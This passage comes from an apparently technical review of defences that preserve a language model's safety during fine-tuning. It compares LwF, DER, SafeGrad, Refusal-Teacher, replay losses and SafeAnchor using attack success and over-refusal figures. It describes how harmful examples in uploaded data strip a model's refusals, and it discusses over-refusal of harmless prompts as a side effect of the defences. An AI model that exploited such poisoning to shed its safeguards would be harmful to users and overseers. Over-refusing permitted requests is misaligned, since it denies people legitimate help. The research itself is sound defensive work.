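| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
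| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

DER was safer on every task, but the gap between the methods was small compared with the damage either one prevented. LwF came close to DER's safety with no harmful requests among its anchors, presumably because holding the final hidden states in place on thousands of ordinary prompts limits side effects elsewhere. LwF lost more accuracy on GSM8K, 4.4 points against 2.8 for DER.

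Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that matter most to the earlier task, worked less well, leaving attack success at 44.8% on GSM8K. Two methods besides DER that store safety examples kept attack success below 2% on all three tasks, so DER's results on harmless data may be due more to the stored requests than to matching logits.

### Uploads that contain harmful answers

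Alssum and colleagues next replaced part of the upload with harmful requests and answers from the BeaverTails collection, keeping the total number of examples fixed. On GSM8K, attack success changed with the harmful ratio as follows (in percent):

| Method | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.2 | Ratio 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| LwF | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
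| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Lisa | 0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |

Lisa, an earlier defence, alternates between training on the customer's data and on stored safety data. Lisa and DER degraded slowly, while LwF lost most of its effect between ratios of 0.1 and 0.2. LwF was also less accurate on the task than DER at a ratio of 0.2, with 18.2% against 20.0%.

The LwF figures at a ratio of 0.1 need checking. The paper reports harmless uploads and uploads with 10% harmful data in separate tables, but LwF has the same attack success in both: 2.7% on GSM8K, 2.1% on SST2 and 4.3% on code. Its accuracy is also identical on GSM8K and SST2, and differs only slightly on code (18.9% and 18.3%). Separate runs on different data would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so some of the numbers may be in the wrong table. The comparison of harmful ratios lists 2.8% for harmless data, but that isn't enough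 to tell which numbers are misplaced. If the figures at 0.1 are wrong, LwF may already have been failing at that ratio, and the sudden jump would partly be an artefact. The failures at 0.2 and 0.3 don't depend on the duplicated numbers.

Results on two other models give some reason for suspicion. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, attack success on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B was 12.5% and 11.1% with LwF, 7.1% and 4.0% with DER, and about 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. The table doesn't list a harmful ratio, but the paper's default is 0.1. LwF also reduced Mistral's accuracy from 49.8% to 36.6%, while DER reduced it only to 48.2%.

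LwF looks better on over-refusal. At a ratio of 0.1, the LwF model refused 3.0% of harmless requests after GSM8K, 1.4% after SST2 and 2.1% after code. The DER model refused 14.4%, 8.9% and 16.1%, and ordinary fine-tuning gave about 1%. All these rates are averages over XSTest and two parts of OR-Bench. However, they come from the same setting as the doubtful attack success figures, and a model that had lost most of its refusals would also score well here.

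Alssum and colleagues suggest that the additional safety data make DER more sensitive to anything that looks harmful. DER may instead have preserved the aligned model's own over-refusal, as a penalty for departing from that model's outputs should. Their table has no row for the aligned model before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. If that model refused far fewer harmless requests, the anchors have made the fine-tuned model refuse prompts that merely resemble them, and a provider could try adding harmless prompts of this kind to the buffer.

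DER doesn't seem to need the full buffer. On GSM8K, attack success was 3.5% with 50 stored examples, 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250, and accuracy stayed between 20.4% and 21.8%. The figures for 250 match those from the run with 10% harmful data, so the smaller buffers were probably tested with 10% too. Alssum and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal at the smaller sizes, so it's unclear whether a provider can reduce it by storing fewer examples.

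### Why a task-data anchor may break

Suppose a harmful request and its harmful answer make up a share w of the upload. Their contribution to the LwF loss is

w · ( task loss + β · ‖ h − h_ref ‖² )

As with the KL penalty, the task loss favours compliance here and the penalty favours refusal, at least until the harmful-prefix problem sets in.

Since w multiplies both terms, a higher harmful ratio strengthens them equally. A model that could fit every example separately would reach the same compromise at ratios of 0.1 and 0.2. The conflict between the terms therefore doesn't by itself explain why LwF failed at one ratio and apparently not at the other.

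The length of training might explain the difference between ratios of 0.1 and 0.2. The penalty's gradient is zero at the start, so at first nothing counteracts the harmful answers. At a ratio of 0.1, training may end before the model reaches the compromise between those answers and the penalty. Three passes over the data contain 1,500 harmful examples at that ratio and 3,000 at 0.2. If the extra examples lower the probability of refusing from just above one half to just below it, the most likely answer changes from refusal to compliance on many requests at once. A gradual change in probabilities would then produce an abrupt change in attack success.

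DER avoids the direct conflict because no training answer contradicts the reference model on the stored requests. It also averages over its buffer separately, so the weight on those anchors stays at λ whatever the customer uploads. To satisfy both terms, the model would have to comply with the customer's harmful requests and still refuse very similar ones in the buffer. DER's low attack success suggests that the buffer influenced the model's answers to most new harmful requests more than the customer's data did.

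This account is untested. A simple check would be to record the LwF penalty separately for harmful and harmless examples. A large penalty on the harmful ones would mean that the task loss had outweighed it. Alssum and colleagues don't report how the results change with β. A larger value might have kept LwF safe at 0.2 while lowering accuracy further.

Alssum and colleagues give a different explanation. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) trained student networks to match a teacher and found this harder on data that the teacher had not been trained on. Alssum and colleagues regard harmful examples as an extreme case of such data. When 50,000 synthetic images were added to the training set in the 2021 study, a student image classifier agreed with a teacher of the same design on only 95% of the student's own training images. When the student was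 trained on heavily distorted images, the figure was about 60%.

But most of their students started from random weights. In a separate experiment, Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's weights, and agreement rose to nearly 100% once the teacher's share reached 37.5%. A fine-tuned model starts with all of the reference model's weights. The task loss then moves it away, and Stanton and colleagues left the equivalent term out of their main experiments. The aligned model had also learned to refuse 5,000 of the harmful requests, so only the harmful answers were foreign to it. The explanation doesn't account for the timing either, because the harmful examples are as foreign at a ratio of 0.1 as at 0.2. The work of Stanton and colleagues therefore gives little support for this explanation, and the conflict with the task loss seems more likely.

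### Prompts or matched quantity

LwF and DER differ in what they match as well as in their anchors, so the comparison can't show that the anchors made the difference. The two quantities are closely related. If the output layer multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix W, the squared error on the logits is

‖ W (h − h_ref) ‖²

Both penalties are then zero when the hidden states are equal. When the states differ, W gives some differences more weight than others, and the same coefficient can make the two penalties very different in strength.

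Kaczér and colleagues tested the same anchors with a KL penalty and with LDIFS, which penalizes the squared distance between hidden states at every fifth layer, and the choice of penalty mattered a great deal. On the legal-advice data, KL removed over 90% of the broad misalignment, while LDIFS left it at 26.75%, slightly higher than with no penalty. Changing the LDIFS coefficient from 0.01 to 1 made almost no difference. LDIFS didn't hinder the swapped arithmetic either, so it probably constrained the model's outputs very little. The KL result also shows that a task-data anchor can work even when the upload contains harmful answers, at least when the requests are innocent.

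*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) tested LDIFS on Llama2-7B and SST2 over a range of harmful ratios. The harmful score was 51.7% with harmless data, 68.8% at a ratio of 0.1 and 72.3% at 0.2, compared with 52.3%, 79.0% and 79.4% without a defence. There was no sudden loss of protection because LDIFS gave little to begin with. These runs made 20 passes over the data instead of three, so they don't contradict the LwF results, but they don't reproduce LwF's success at low ratios either.

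Alssum and colleagues did not test hidden-state matching on stored harmful requests. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama3.1-8B with eight stored requests, comparing only the final hidden state at the last token of each request, from which the model computes the first token of its answer. After training on SST2, the harmful score was 5.8% at a ratio of 0.1, 8.2% at 0.2 and 7.3% at 0.3, and task accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. In the same tests, Qi and colleagues' constraint, which acts on the customer's own tokens, gave 25.9%, 29.9% and 33.3%. Hidden-state matching therefore does not by itself explain why LwF failed at 0.2, which makes the source of the anchors the more likely cause.

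The penalty's effect depended heavily on the layer. When Lu and colleagues applied it to a layer between the 2nd and the 30th, the harmful score stayed above 50%, because the later layers could still change the output. The score fell to 5.8% only when they used the 32nd and last layer. This may be why LwF, which also uses the last hidden state, did much better than LDIFS on harmless data.

Lu and colleagues drew their anchors, attack data and test requests from separate parts of one collection, BeaverTails, which probably made it easier for the protection to carry over. The test of DER was harder in this respect because its anchors came from WildJailbreak, its attack data from BeaverTails and its test requests from three other sets.

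## How few harmful requests are enough: SafeGrad

DER still worked with 50 stored requests, and Lu and colleagues used only eight, so a provider may not need a large collection. Yi and colleagues tested this by varying the number of anchors from 10 to 200 in SafeGrad, their method published in August 2025. SafeGrad combines a KL penalty on harmful requests with a rule that alters the customer's gradient whenever following it would increase the penalty.

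### The update, step by step

At each training step, the code draws a batch of the customer's examples and computes g_user, the gradient of the task loss. It then draws a batch of anchors, which are harmful requests paired with safe answers, and computes g_align, the gradient of the forward KL penalty on them.

Training moves the weights against the gradient. A step that reduces the task loss will therefore increase the anchor penalty if the two gradients point in opposing directions, which is the case when

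g_user · g_align < 0

When the code detects such a conflict, it removes the opposing part of the customer's gradient by projection:

g′ = g_user − ( g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖² ) · g_align

Otherwise g′ is simply g_user. The weights then move against g′ + ρ · g_align, with ρ = 1 by default.

Take a model with just two weights, where g_user = (2, −6) and g_align = (1, 2). Their product is 2 − 12 = −10, so they conflict. Since ‖g_align‖² is 5, the formula adds 2 · (1, 2) to the customer's gradient, giving g′ = (4, −2). This is at right angles to g_align, because 4 · 1 − 2 · 2 = 0. Adding g_align once more gives the final update, (5, 0). With a small learning rate η, the losses change by approximately these amounts:

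| Update | Direction | Task loss | Anchor penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient only | (2, −6) | −40η | +10η |
| Weighted sum, ρ = 1 | (3, −4) | −30η | +5η |
| SafeGrad, ρ = 1 | (5, 0) | −10η | −5η |

The ordinary weighted sum still lets the penalty rise. SafeGrad lowers it, but makes only a third as much progress on the task.

An ordinary penalty with ρ = 3 would give the same update, since (2, −6) + 3 · (1, 2) = (5, 0). In general, projection raises the weight on the anchors from ρ to ρ + c, where c = −g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖², and recalculates c at every step. This adjustment may be why the choice of ρ mattered little. When Yi and colleagues raised ρ from 0.5 to 100, the harmful score fell only from 4.4% to 3.4%, and task accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%.

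The projection guarantees a lower penalty only for small steps of plain gradient descent, and only on the anchors in the current batch. The experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the gradient separately for each weight and carries over part of earlier steps, so the actual step may not be at right angles to g_align. *SPARD* (2026) describes a later method that takes the task step first, then checks the loss on a batch of safety examples and corrects the weights only if that loss exceeds a threshold. This avoids tuning a penalty weight but still requires setting the threshold.

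### Whether harmless data conflict too

Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. They concluded that harmless data does not conflict with safety.

*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), by contrast, reports harmful effects across layers on harmless mathematics problems as well as on harmful data, using its own score for whether a gradient degrades safety. The two findings are compatible if an average near zero hides conflicts in some batches or layers. SafeGrad would detect a conflict in an individual batch, so it might also help with harmless uploads. But SafeGrad's main results start at a harmful ratio of 0.05 and don't show whether it would prevent the damage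 done by data such as Alpaca.

### Results as the harmful ratio rises

The default experiment fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a chat model from Google, on 1,000 examples for ten epochs. The harmless part came from SST2, the film-review task. Each defence that needed safety data received 100 examples. Harmful scores, in percent, come from 1,000 test requests:

| Method | Ratio 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
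|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| BESA | 5.0 | 11.1 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 22.5 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

SafeInstr mixes fixed refusals into the customer's data. BESA also trains on refusals but attaches a secret trigger to them, which the provider later adds to every user's prompt. PTST leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and restores them when the model is in use.

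At a ratio of 0.05, SafeInstr did as well as SafeGrad, so a provider expecting few harmful examples would gain little from the more complicated method. At higher ratios, every other defence weakened while SafeGrad barely changed. SafeGrad's task accuracy averaged 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The results were similar on other models and tasks. Averaged over the five ratios, SafeGrad's harmful score was 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 53.1% and 45.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. On GSM8K, SafeGrad gave Gemma an average harmful score of 3.8% and an accuracy of 66.2%, compared with 60.0% accuracy for ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty may have preserved some of the model's mathematical ability.

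The size of SafeGrad's lead depends partly on how well the competing methods were set up. Lisa reached 44.5% here at a ratio of 0.25, but only 7.1% at 0.3 in the study by Alssum and colleagues. The models, tasks and safety data all differed, and 100 safety examples may be too few for Lisa.

### Ten anchors against two hundred

To find out how many anchors SafeGrad needs, Yi and colleagues repeated the default experiment, at a harmful ratio of 0.1, with different numbers of them:

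| Anchors | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score (%) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Task accuracy (%) | 93.8 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 93.7 |

The curve is essentially flat. The highest and lowest scores differ by 11 unsafe answers out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. Ten anchors were enough to offset 100 harmful examples in the customer's data.

When Yi and colleagues replaced the KL loss with ordinary training on ten fixed refusals, the harmful score was 31.5%. They write that this version needed at least 100 examples to reach comparable safety. A separate comparison gives 11.7% for fixed refusals and 4.4% for KL. Its other figures match the runs at a ratio of 0.2, so some of the gap may remain at higher ratios.

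Yi and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of information in each anchor, because the reference model's full distribution also shows which alternatives to the stored token are acceptable and by what margin.

Part of the advantage may have a simpler explanation. Suppose the aligned model opens its answer to some request with "I cannot" with probability 0.60, "I'm sorry" with 0.35 and anything else with 0.05, and the stored refusal begins "I'm sorry". Before the fine-tuned model drifts from the aligned one, the KL gradient is zero. The supervised gradient already raises the score of "I'm sorry" by 0.65 units and lowers the score of "I cannot" by 0.60, although both are refusals, so most of the training signal goes into changing the wording.

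If fine-tuning then changes the probabilities to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, the KL gradient raises the probability of both refusals and lowers that of everything else, while the supervised gradient still lowers the probability of "I cannot". SafeGrad's projection depends on the direction of g_align, so it is also less useful when g_align partly concerns wording.

Memorization is another likely problem. The default run has 1,000 steps, so if the anchor batches contain ten examples, as the customer's batches do, the model trains on each of ten anchors 1,000 times. That is enough to memorize ten fixed refusals. Memorizing full distributions is harder, though a large model could probably do that too.

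### A single refusal can repair a model

Fixed refusals can work with even less data if the model is trained on them after the customer's fine-tuning. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples and then trained them for ten epochs on a single refusal to "How can I bypass system security checks?". The harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.5% to 95.5%, and training on the refusal lowered it to 0%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 12.1% to 98.8% and then fell to 10.0%. In the runs that included a customer task, performance on that task hardly changed.

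The choice of refusal mattered. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, three general refusals each reduced attack success from 95.2% to between 0% and 0.3%, while one about malware reduced it only to 16.4% and one about financial advice to 15.2%. Zhang, He and colleagues chose the single example for their final training from 256 candidates, using an algorithm that favours a small KL divergence from the aligned model on harmful requests.

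Ten fixed refusals may therefore contain enough information to restore safety. In SafeGrad, harmful answers counteract them throughout training, which doesn't happen in the repair method. Zhang, He and colleagues also offer a reason why a few requests might be enough for either method. They found that the main directions of the gradient from one general refusal largely matched those from the whole candidate set, with an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1 across four models. Different refusals therefore change the weights in much the same way.

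The repaired Llama model's rate was below its original 1.5%, which could mean that it had become more likely to refuse requests in general. Zhang, He and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, and neither did Yi and colleagues.

### What the anchor-count experiment leaves open

Every run in the anchor-count experiment used gradient projection, so the flat curve does not show that ten anchors would be enough for an ordinary KL penalty. With projection, c can increase the weight on the anchors whenever the customer's data conflict with them. An ordinary penalty lacks this adjustment and might need more anchors or a larger λ.

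At a ratio of 0.2, mixing fixed refusals into the data gave a harmful score of 32.7%, fixed refusals with projection gave 11.7%, and KL with projection gave 4.4%. There is no result for KL without projection, so the closest comparison is DER, which uses an ordinary penalty. DER's success with 50 examples suggests that projection may be unnecessary at that size, but there is no DER result for ten examples.

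The anchors, the harmful training data and the test requests all came from the BeaverTails family of datasets, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Ten anchors may therefore not be enough for requests from other sources. Zhang, He and colleagues tested the single refusal more strictly, because they kept their candidates separate from their test benchmarks.

### Refusal-Teacher: soft labels and a filter

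*Refusal-Feature-guided Teacher for Safe Finetuning via Data Filtering and Alignment Distillation* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents Refusal-Teacher, which filters out harmful examples before the customer's model trains on them. It also uses soft refusal labels, which are a teacher model's probabilities for each token of a refusal. Fine-tuning starts from an unaligned model and the teacher is a separate model, so the KL penalty is already large at the first step. The penalty has to train the model to refuse, whereas SafeGrad only preserves existing refusals.

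The provider first trains the teacher on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. During this training, the code computes a "refusal feature", the difference between the average hidden state for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones. An extra loss pushes harmful requests towards this direction and harmless ones away from it. During the customer's job, the teacher discards any example whose request lies close to the refusal feature. It also supplies soft labels for as many safety examples as the customer has uploaded, which is 1,000 by default.

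On Llama3-8B with GSM8K, the harmful score stayed between 0.6% and 1.3% as the harmful ratio rose from 0 to 1. Ham and colleagues then removed the filter and replaced the soft labels with fixed refusals, separately and together, at a ratio of 0.1. These are the harmful scores, with task accuracy in brackets, all in percent:

| | Fixed refusals | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 14.0 (48.7) | 8.9 (46.6) |
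| Filter | 0.7 (47.3) | 0.5 (49.0) |

The filter accounts for nearly all of the protection. Without the filter, soft labels helped, but far less than KL did in SafeGrad's ten-anchor test, perhaps because 1,000 fixed refusals already cover a wide range of requests and wordings. In the paper's 2026 revision, soft labels alone reduced the conflict between the gradients but did not lower the harmful score (2.2%, against 2.0% for fixed refusals). So the evidence that soft labels improve safety when data are plentiful is weak.

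Raising the temperature T from 1 to 5 increased the harmful score at every penalty weight Ham and colleagues tried, from 0.5% to 12.8% at the default weight. They suggest that the student followed the teacher less closely at the higher temperature. A higher temperature flattens both models' distributions, which gives unlikely tokens more influence on the penalty, so it might be expected to lower the score if distributions help because those tokens carry much of the safety information.

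The filter removes many harmless examples from instruction-style data. It caught at least 99.9% of the harmful examples in each of four tests and kept 97.7% of the harmless GSM8K examples, but it kept only 77.0% of those from AlpacaEval, a set of varied everyday requests. A customer with similar data would lose almost a quarter of their harmless examples.

Much of the method's success also depends on the specially trained teacher. When Ham and colleagues used an ordinary aligned model as both the teacher and the starting point, the harmful score fell only slightly, from 18.7% to 13.9% for Llama3-8B-Instruct and from 22.8% to 20.6% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

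## Matching the reference model or teaching refusals on the same prompts

Yi and colleagues compared KL matching with fixed refusals but did not measure over-refusal. George Ruellan and Diana Benavides-Prado measured it in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They applied both methods to the same stored prompts and completions, so differences in the results come from the loss.

### One buffer and four losses

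Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in sequence: code generation, German-language summaries and science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples and lasted three epochs. Into every task's data they mixed the same buffer of 500 examples. Of these, 350 pair a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 pair a benign look-alike (a harmless prompt that resembles one a model should refuse) with a helpful answer. The loss is

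L = L_task + β · CE( f(x), y ) + α · MSE( f(x), z )

where x is a stored prompt, y its stored completion, f(x) the fine-tuned model's logits along that completion, and z the original model's logits on the same text. CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and MSE the mean squared difference. The original model remains the reference through all three tasks.

Setting each coefficient to 0 or 1 gives four conditions. Plain fine-tuning sets both to 0, supervised replay sets only β to 1, logit matching (DER) sets only α to 1, and the fourth condition sets both to 1. The code averages each term over its own examples, so a single stored example in a batch counts as much as all the task examples in that batch together. The refusals therefore carry much more weight than they would in ordinary interleaving.

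The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer, and the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused in XSTest and in OR-Bench's hard subset. Each figure is an average over three task orders:

| | Mistral: HarmBench | Mistral: XSTest | Mistral: OR-Bench-hard | Llama: HarmBench | Llama: XSTest | Llama: OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
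| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Logit matching | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

After plain fine-tuning, Llama answered many more harmful requests, but it also stopped refusing most of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-hard. Logit matching prevented both changes.

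Supervised replay nearly eliminated harmful answers from Mistral, but the model then refused two thirds of the OR-Bench-hard prompts. Llama's refusals on that benchmark had little room to rise, so the increase is clearer on XSTest, where supervised replay led it to refuse about 62 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 12 originally. Llama also gave harmful answers to about nine fewer of the 240 HarmBench requests than it did with logit matching, but that improvement doesn't justify the added refusals when the reference model is already safe.

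The OR-Bench-hard rates overstate how often these models refuse ordinary users, because the hard subset consists of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones and kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. A typical prompt in the collection asks for legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered. In the paper's own tests, Llama-3-8B refused 69.3% of the hard subset and three Mistral models refused 10 to 14%, close to the starting rates here. The benchmark is most useful for comparing versions of the same model.

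### What the combination adds

On Llama, adding logit matching to supervised replay cut refusals on XSTest by more than half, while harmful answers barely increased. The combination helped Mistral less: harmful answers rose from 1.0% to 7.1%, and the model still refused 60.5% of OR-Bench-hard prompts.

Supervised replay has a smaller effect on Mistral when combined with logit matching. It lowers attack success by 68.6 points when added to plain fine-tuning, but by only 39.6 when added to logit matching. Much of this difference is unavoidable, since matching had already brought the rate down to 46.7% and it cannot fall below zero. That limit does not apply to over-refusal, where supervised replay raises XSTest refusals by 25 points without matching and by 9 with it, so matching does seem to reduce the general shift towards refusal.

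A provider who checked only task performance would have missed all of this, because Mistral's final code score, which measures similarity to the correct code, was between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four conditions.

The contrast between the two methods persisted in several checks. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three random seeds, the standard deviation of attack success was at most 2.5 points. Giving plain fine-tuning the same batches and number of updates as the replay runs changed its average by at most 3.3 points. They also ran one task order on Gemma-2-9B-IT, which originally answered five of the 240 harmful requests (2.1%). Supervised replay reduced this to three and raised refusals on OR-Bench-hard from 79.0% to 91.6%, while matching left it at five and raised refusals to 82.4%.

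Task order mattered a lot for plain fine-tuning. Training on the science questions raised the attack success rate against Llama by less than five points when they came first, but by 13 and 22 points in the two sequences that ended with them. A dataset that does little damage to a freshly aligned model may therefore do much more to one that has already been fine-tuned on other tasks.

### Inheriting the reference model's faults

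Logit matching kept each model close to its original behavior. This preserved Llama's safety but also its over-refusal, and it left Mistral answering almost half of the harmful requests. Alssum and colleagues left open whether their DER models had inherited their over-refusal or learned it. Here, matching changed over-refusal by at most about five points on either model, so inheritance is the more likely explanation.

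Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran the reference model on every candidate prompt before building the buffer. They kept a harmful request only if the model refused it without giving harmful content, and a benign look-alike only if the model answered it. The reference model had therefore behaved well on all 500 anchor prompts, so the faults did not come from them. Mistral's harmful compliance persisted because nothing in the training corrected it.

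The same filter makes the supervised result more surprising, because Mistral already refused all 350 harmful requests in its buffer and supervised replay had no harmful compliance to correct on them. Yet harmful answers to other requests fell from 52.1% to 1.0%, probably because the training made the model more likely to refuse in general. The supervised loss keeps pushing up the probability of the stored refusals, which another model wrote, and each run went through the buffer nine times. A general tendency to refuse would also explain the extra refusals of harmless prompts.

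Without the filter, logit matching could preserve bad behaviour. Suppose a provider stored 350 requests similar to those in HarmBench and used Mistral as the reference model. Mistral answers about half of them, so on roughly 180 anchors the penalty would discourage the fine-tuned model from learning to refuse. Pairing these requests with stored refusals would not solve the problem, because logit matching does not train the model to produce the stored text. With Llama as the reference, the penalty would preserve unnecessary refusals on most anchors resembling OR-Bench-hard.

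The value of an anchor prompt depends on how the reference model answers it, which a provider can check by running the model on each candidate. A single sampled answer is a weak check, because a model that refuses some request 60% of the time has a 60% chance of passing, and matching would then preserve its 40% failure rate. Several samples per prompt would catch more of these cases. The provider could use supervised replay with a correct answer for prompts on which the model fails, and keep matching for the rest. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test this combination, since their filter discarded every prompt on which the original model had failed.

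Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, gives an independent example of inherited over-refusal. Qiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the student, in five stages: logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following. In each stage, the student wrote answers and learned to match a different expert model's probabilities on them. To prevent forgetting, Qiu either replayed prompts from earlier stages, with the student from the previous stage as the reference model, or added a final recovery stage with the saved models from all stages as references.

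The safety expert refused harmful requests well but answered only 25.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while the original student answered 89.4%. Students trained with little replay of the safety prompts still answered 70.9 to 83.1% of the harmless XSTest prompts, but with more replay or a recovery stage, the rate fell to between 16.0 and 26.8%. Half of the 672 safety prompts were benign, so including harmless requests did not keep the student from refusing them when its teacher refused so many. Some students answered less than the expert's 25.2%, so learning refusals from the expert cannot fully explain the drop.

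### Benign look-alikes in the anchor set

With a reference model that does answer harmless requests, the share of benign look-alikes in the buffer appears to matter. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replaced 100 of the harmful requests with benign look-alikes, which changed the ratio from 70:30 to 50:50. They did this only for Mistral, trained with both loss terms, in two task orders (all figures in percent):

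| Last task | Harmful : benign | HarmBench | XSTest | OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 70:30 | 8.3 | 17.6 | 58.8 |
| Code | 50:50 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 48.0 |
| Science questions | 70:30 | 6.7 | 17.6 | 64.6 |
| Science questions | 50:50 | 7.9 | 16.8 | 50.0 |

Refusals on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 and 15 points, more than a change of random seed would probably produce. But they were still far above the original model's 13.0%, and XSTest results hardly changed. The number of requests that got harmful answers rose by 13 in one order and by three in the other. There is no similar comparison for logit matching alone, where benign anchors preserve existing helpful answers instead of teaching new ones.

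The type of look-alike may have limited the benefit. The buffer comes from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset that Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildTeaming at Scale*. WildJailbreak has two kinds of harmless prompts. "Vanilla" ones are direct questions that share keywords or sensitive topics with harmful requests. "Adversarial" ones have no harmful intent but look like jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get around a model's refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado combined vanilla harmful requests with adversarial harmless ones.

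A model could fit that buffer by refusing short, direct questions on sensitive topics and answering long prompts that contain elaborate scenarios. This rule would fail on XSTest and OR-Bench-hard, whose harmless prompts are mostly direct questions. It could also make real jailbreaks more effective.

Results from Jiang and colleagues support the idea that look-alikes mainly help with prompts of their own kind. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on general instruction data plus different parts of WildJailbreak. After training on vanilla harmful requests alone, the model refused 10.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and adding vanilla benign prompts reduced this to 6.4%. When the safety data was adversarial, adding benign prompts reduced refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts from 54.8% to 2.8%, but XSTest refusals only fell from 7.2% to 6.8%. The XSTest differences are small, and these runs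 used supervised training on tens of thousands of safety examples. Still, the results suggest that a provider should include direct benign questions in the buffer as well as jailbreak-style ones.

### SafeAnchor: a reference model that moves

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, combine distribution matching with occasional supervised replay for models that go through several fine-tuning jobs. Their anchor set is 500 examples from BeaverTails, including harmful requests with refusals and benign prompts with helpful answers. The method has three parts:

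- Before each job, it finds the directions in the LoRA weights that most affect the probability of the stored answers. During training, it removes most of the task gradient along those directions. SafeGrad, by contrast, recomputes the direction at every step and acts only when the gradients conflict.
- A forward KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 keeps the model close to the reference model on the anchors.
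- After each job, a safety classifier checks the model's answers to 200 HarmBench requests. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of its original value, the model trains for 200 steps on a mixture of stored examples and task data.

Guo, Wu and Yiu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and coding data in turn. Their safety score averages the refusal rate on HarmBench, truthfulness on TruthfulQA and the absence of social bias on BBQ. They added the parts one at a time:

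| Training | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Gradient projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| With KL penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| With triggered replay | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Projection provided most of the protection, and the KL penalty added only 1.3 points. But projection had left little room for improvement, and no run used the penalty alone, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well matching on these anchors would work without projection. In the same sequence, SafeGrad ended with a safety score of 67.4, and mixing 10% safety data into each job gave 64.8.

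The KL penalty uses the model from just before the current job as its reference, not the original aligned model, so any safety lost in one job is built into the reference for the next. The safety score fell at every stage, from 91.4 to 89.8, 87.1 and 85.2, although this could also happen with a fixed reference. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the original model as the reference, and after three tasks with logit matching, attack success against Llama was slightly below its starting value. The two studies used different models, data and scores, and neither compared a fixed reference with a moving one. If the provider wants to preserve the original model's behaviour, keeping that model as the reference seems safer.

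Triggered replay is meant to catch the accumulated loss, because its threshold depends on the original model's refusal rate. It ran after only three of 15 jobs. The paper is inconsistent about the threshold, because the appendix calculates it from the original model's composite safety score (91.4) instead of its refusal rate, so it is unclear how much loss the check would allow in practice.

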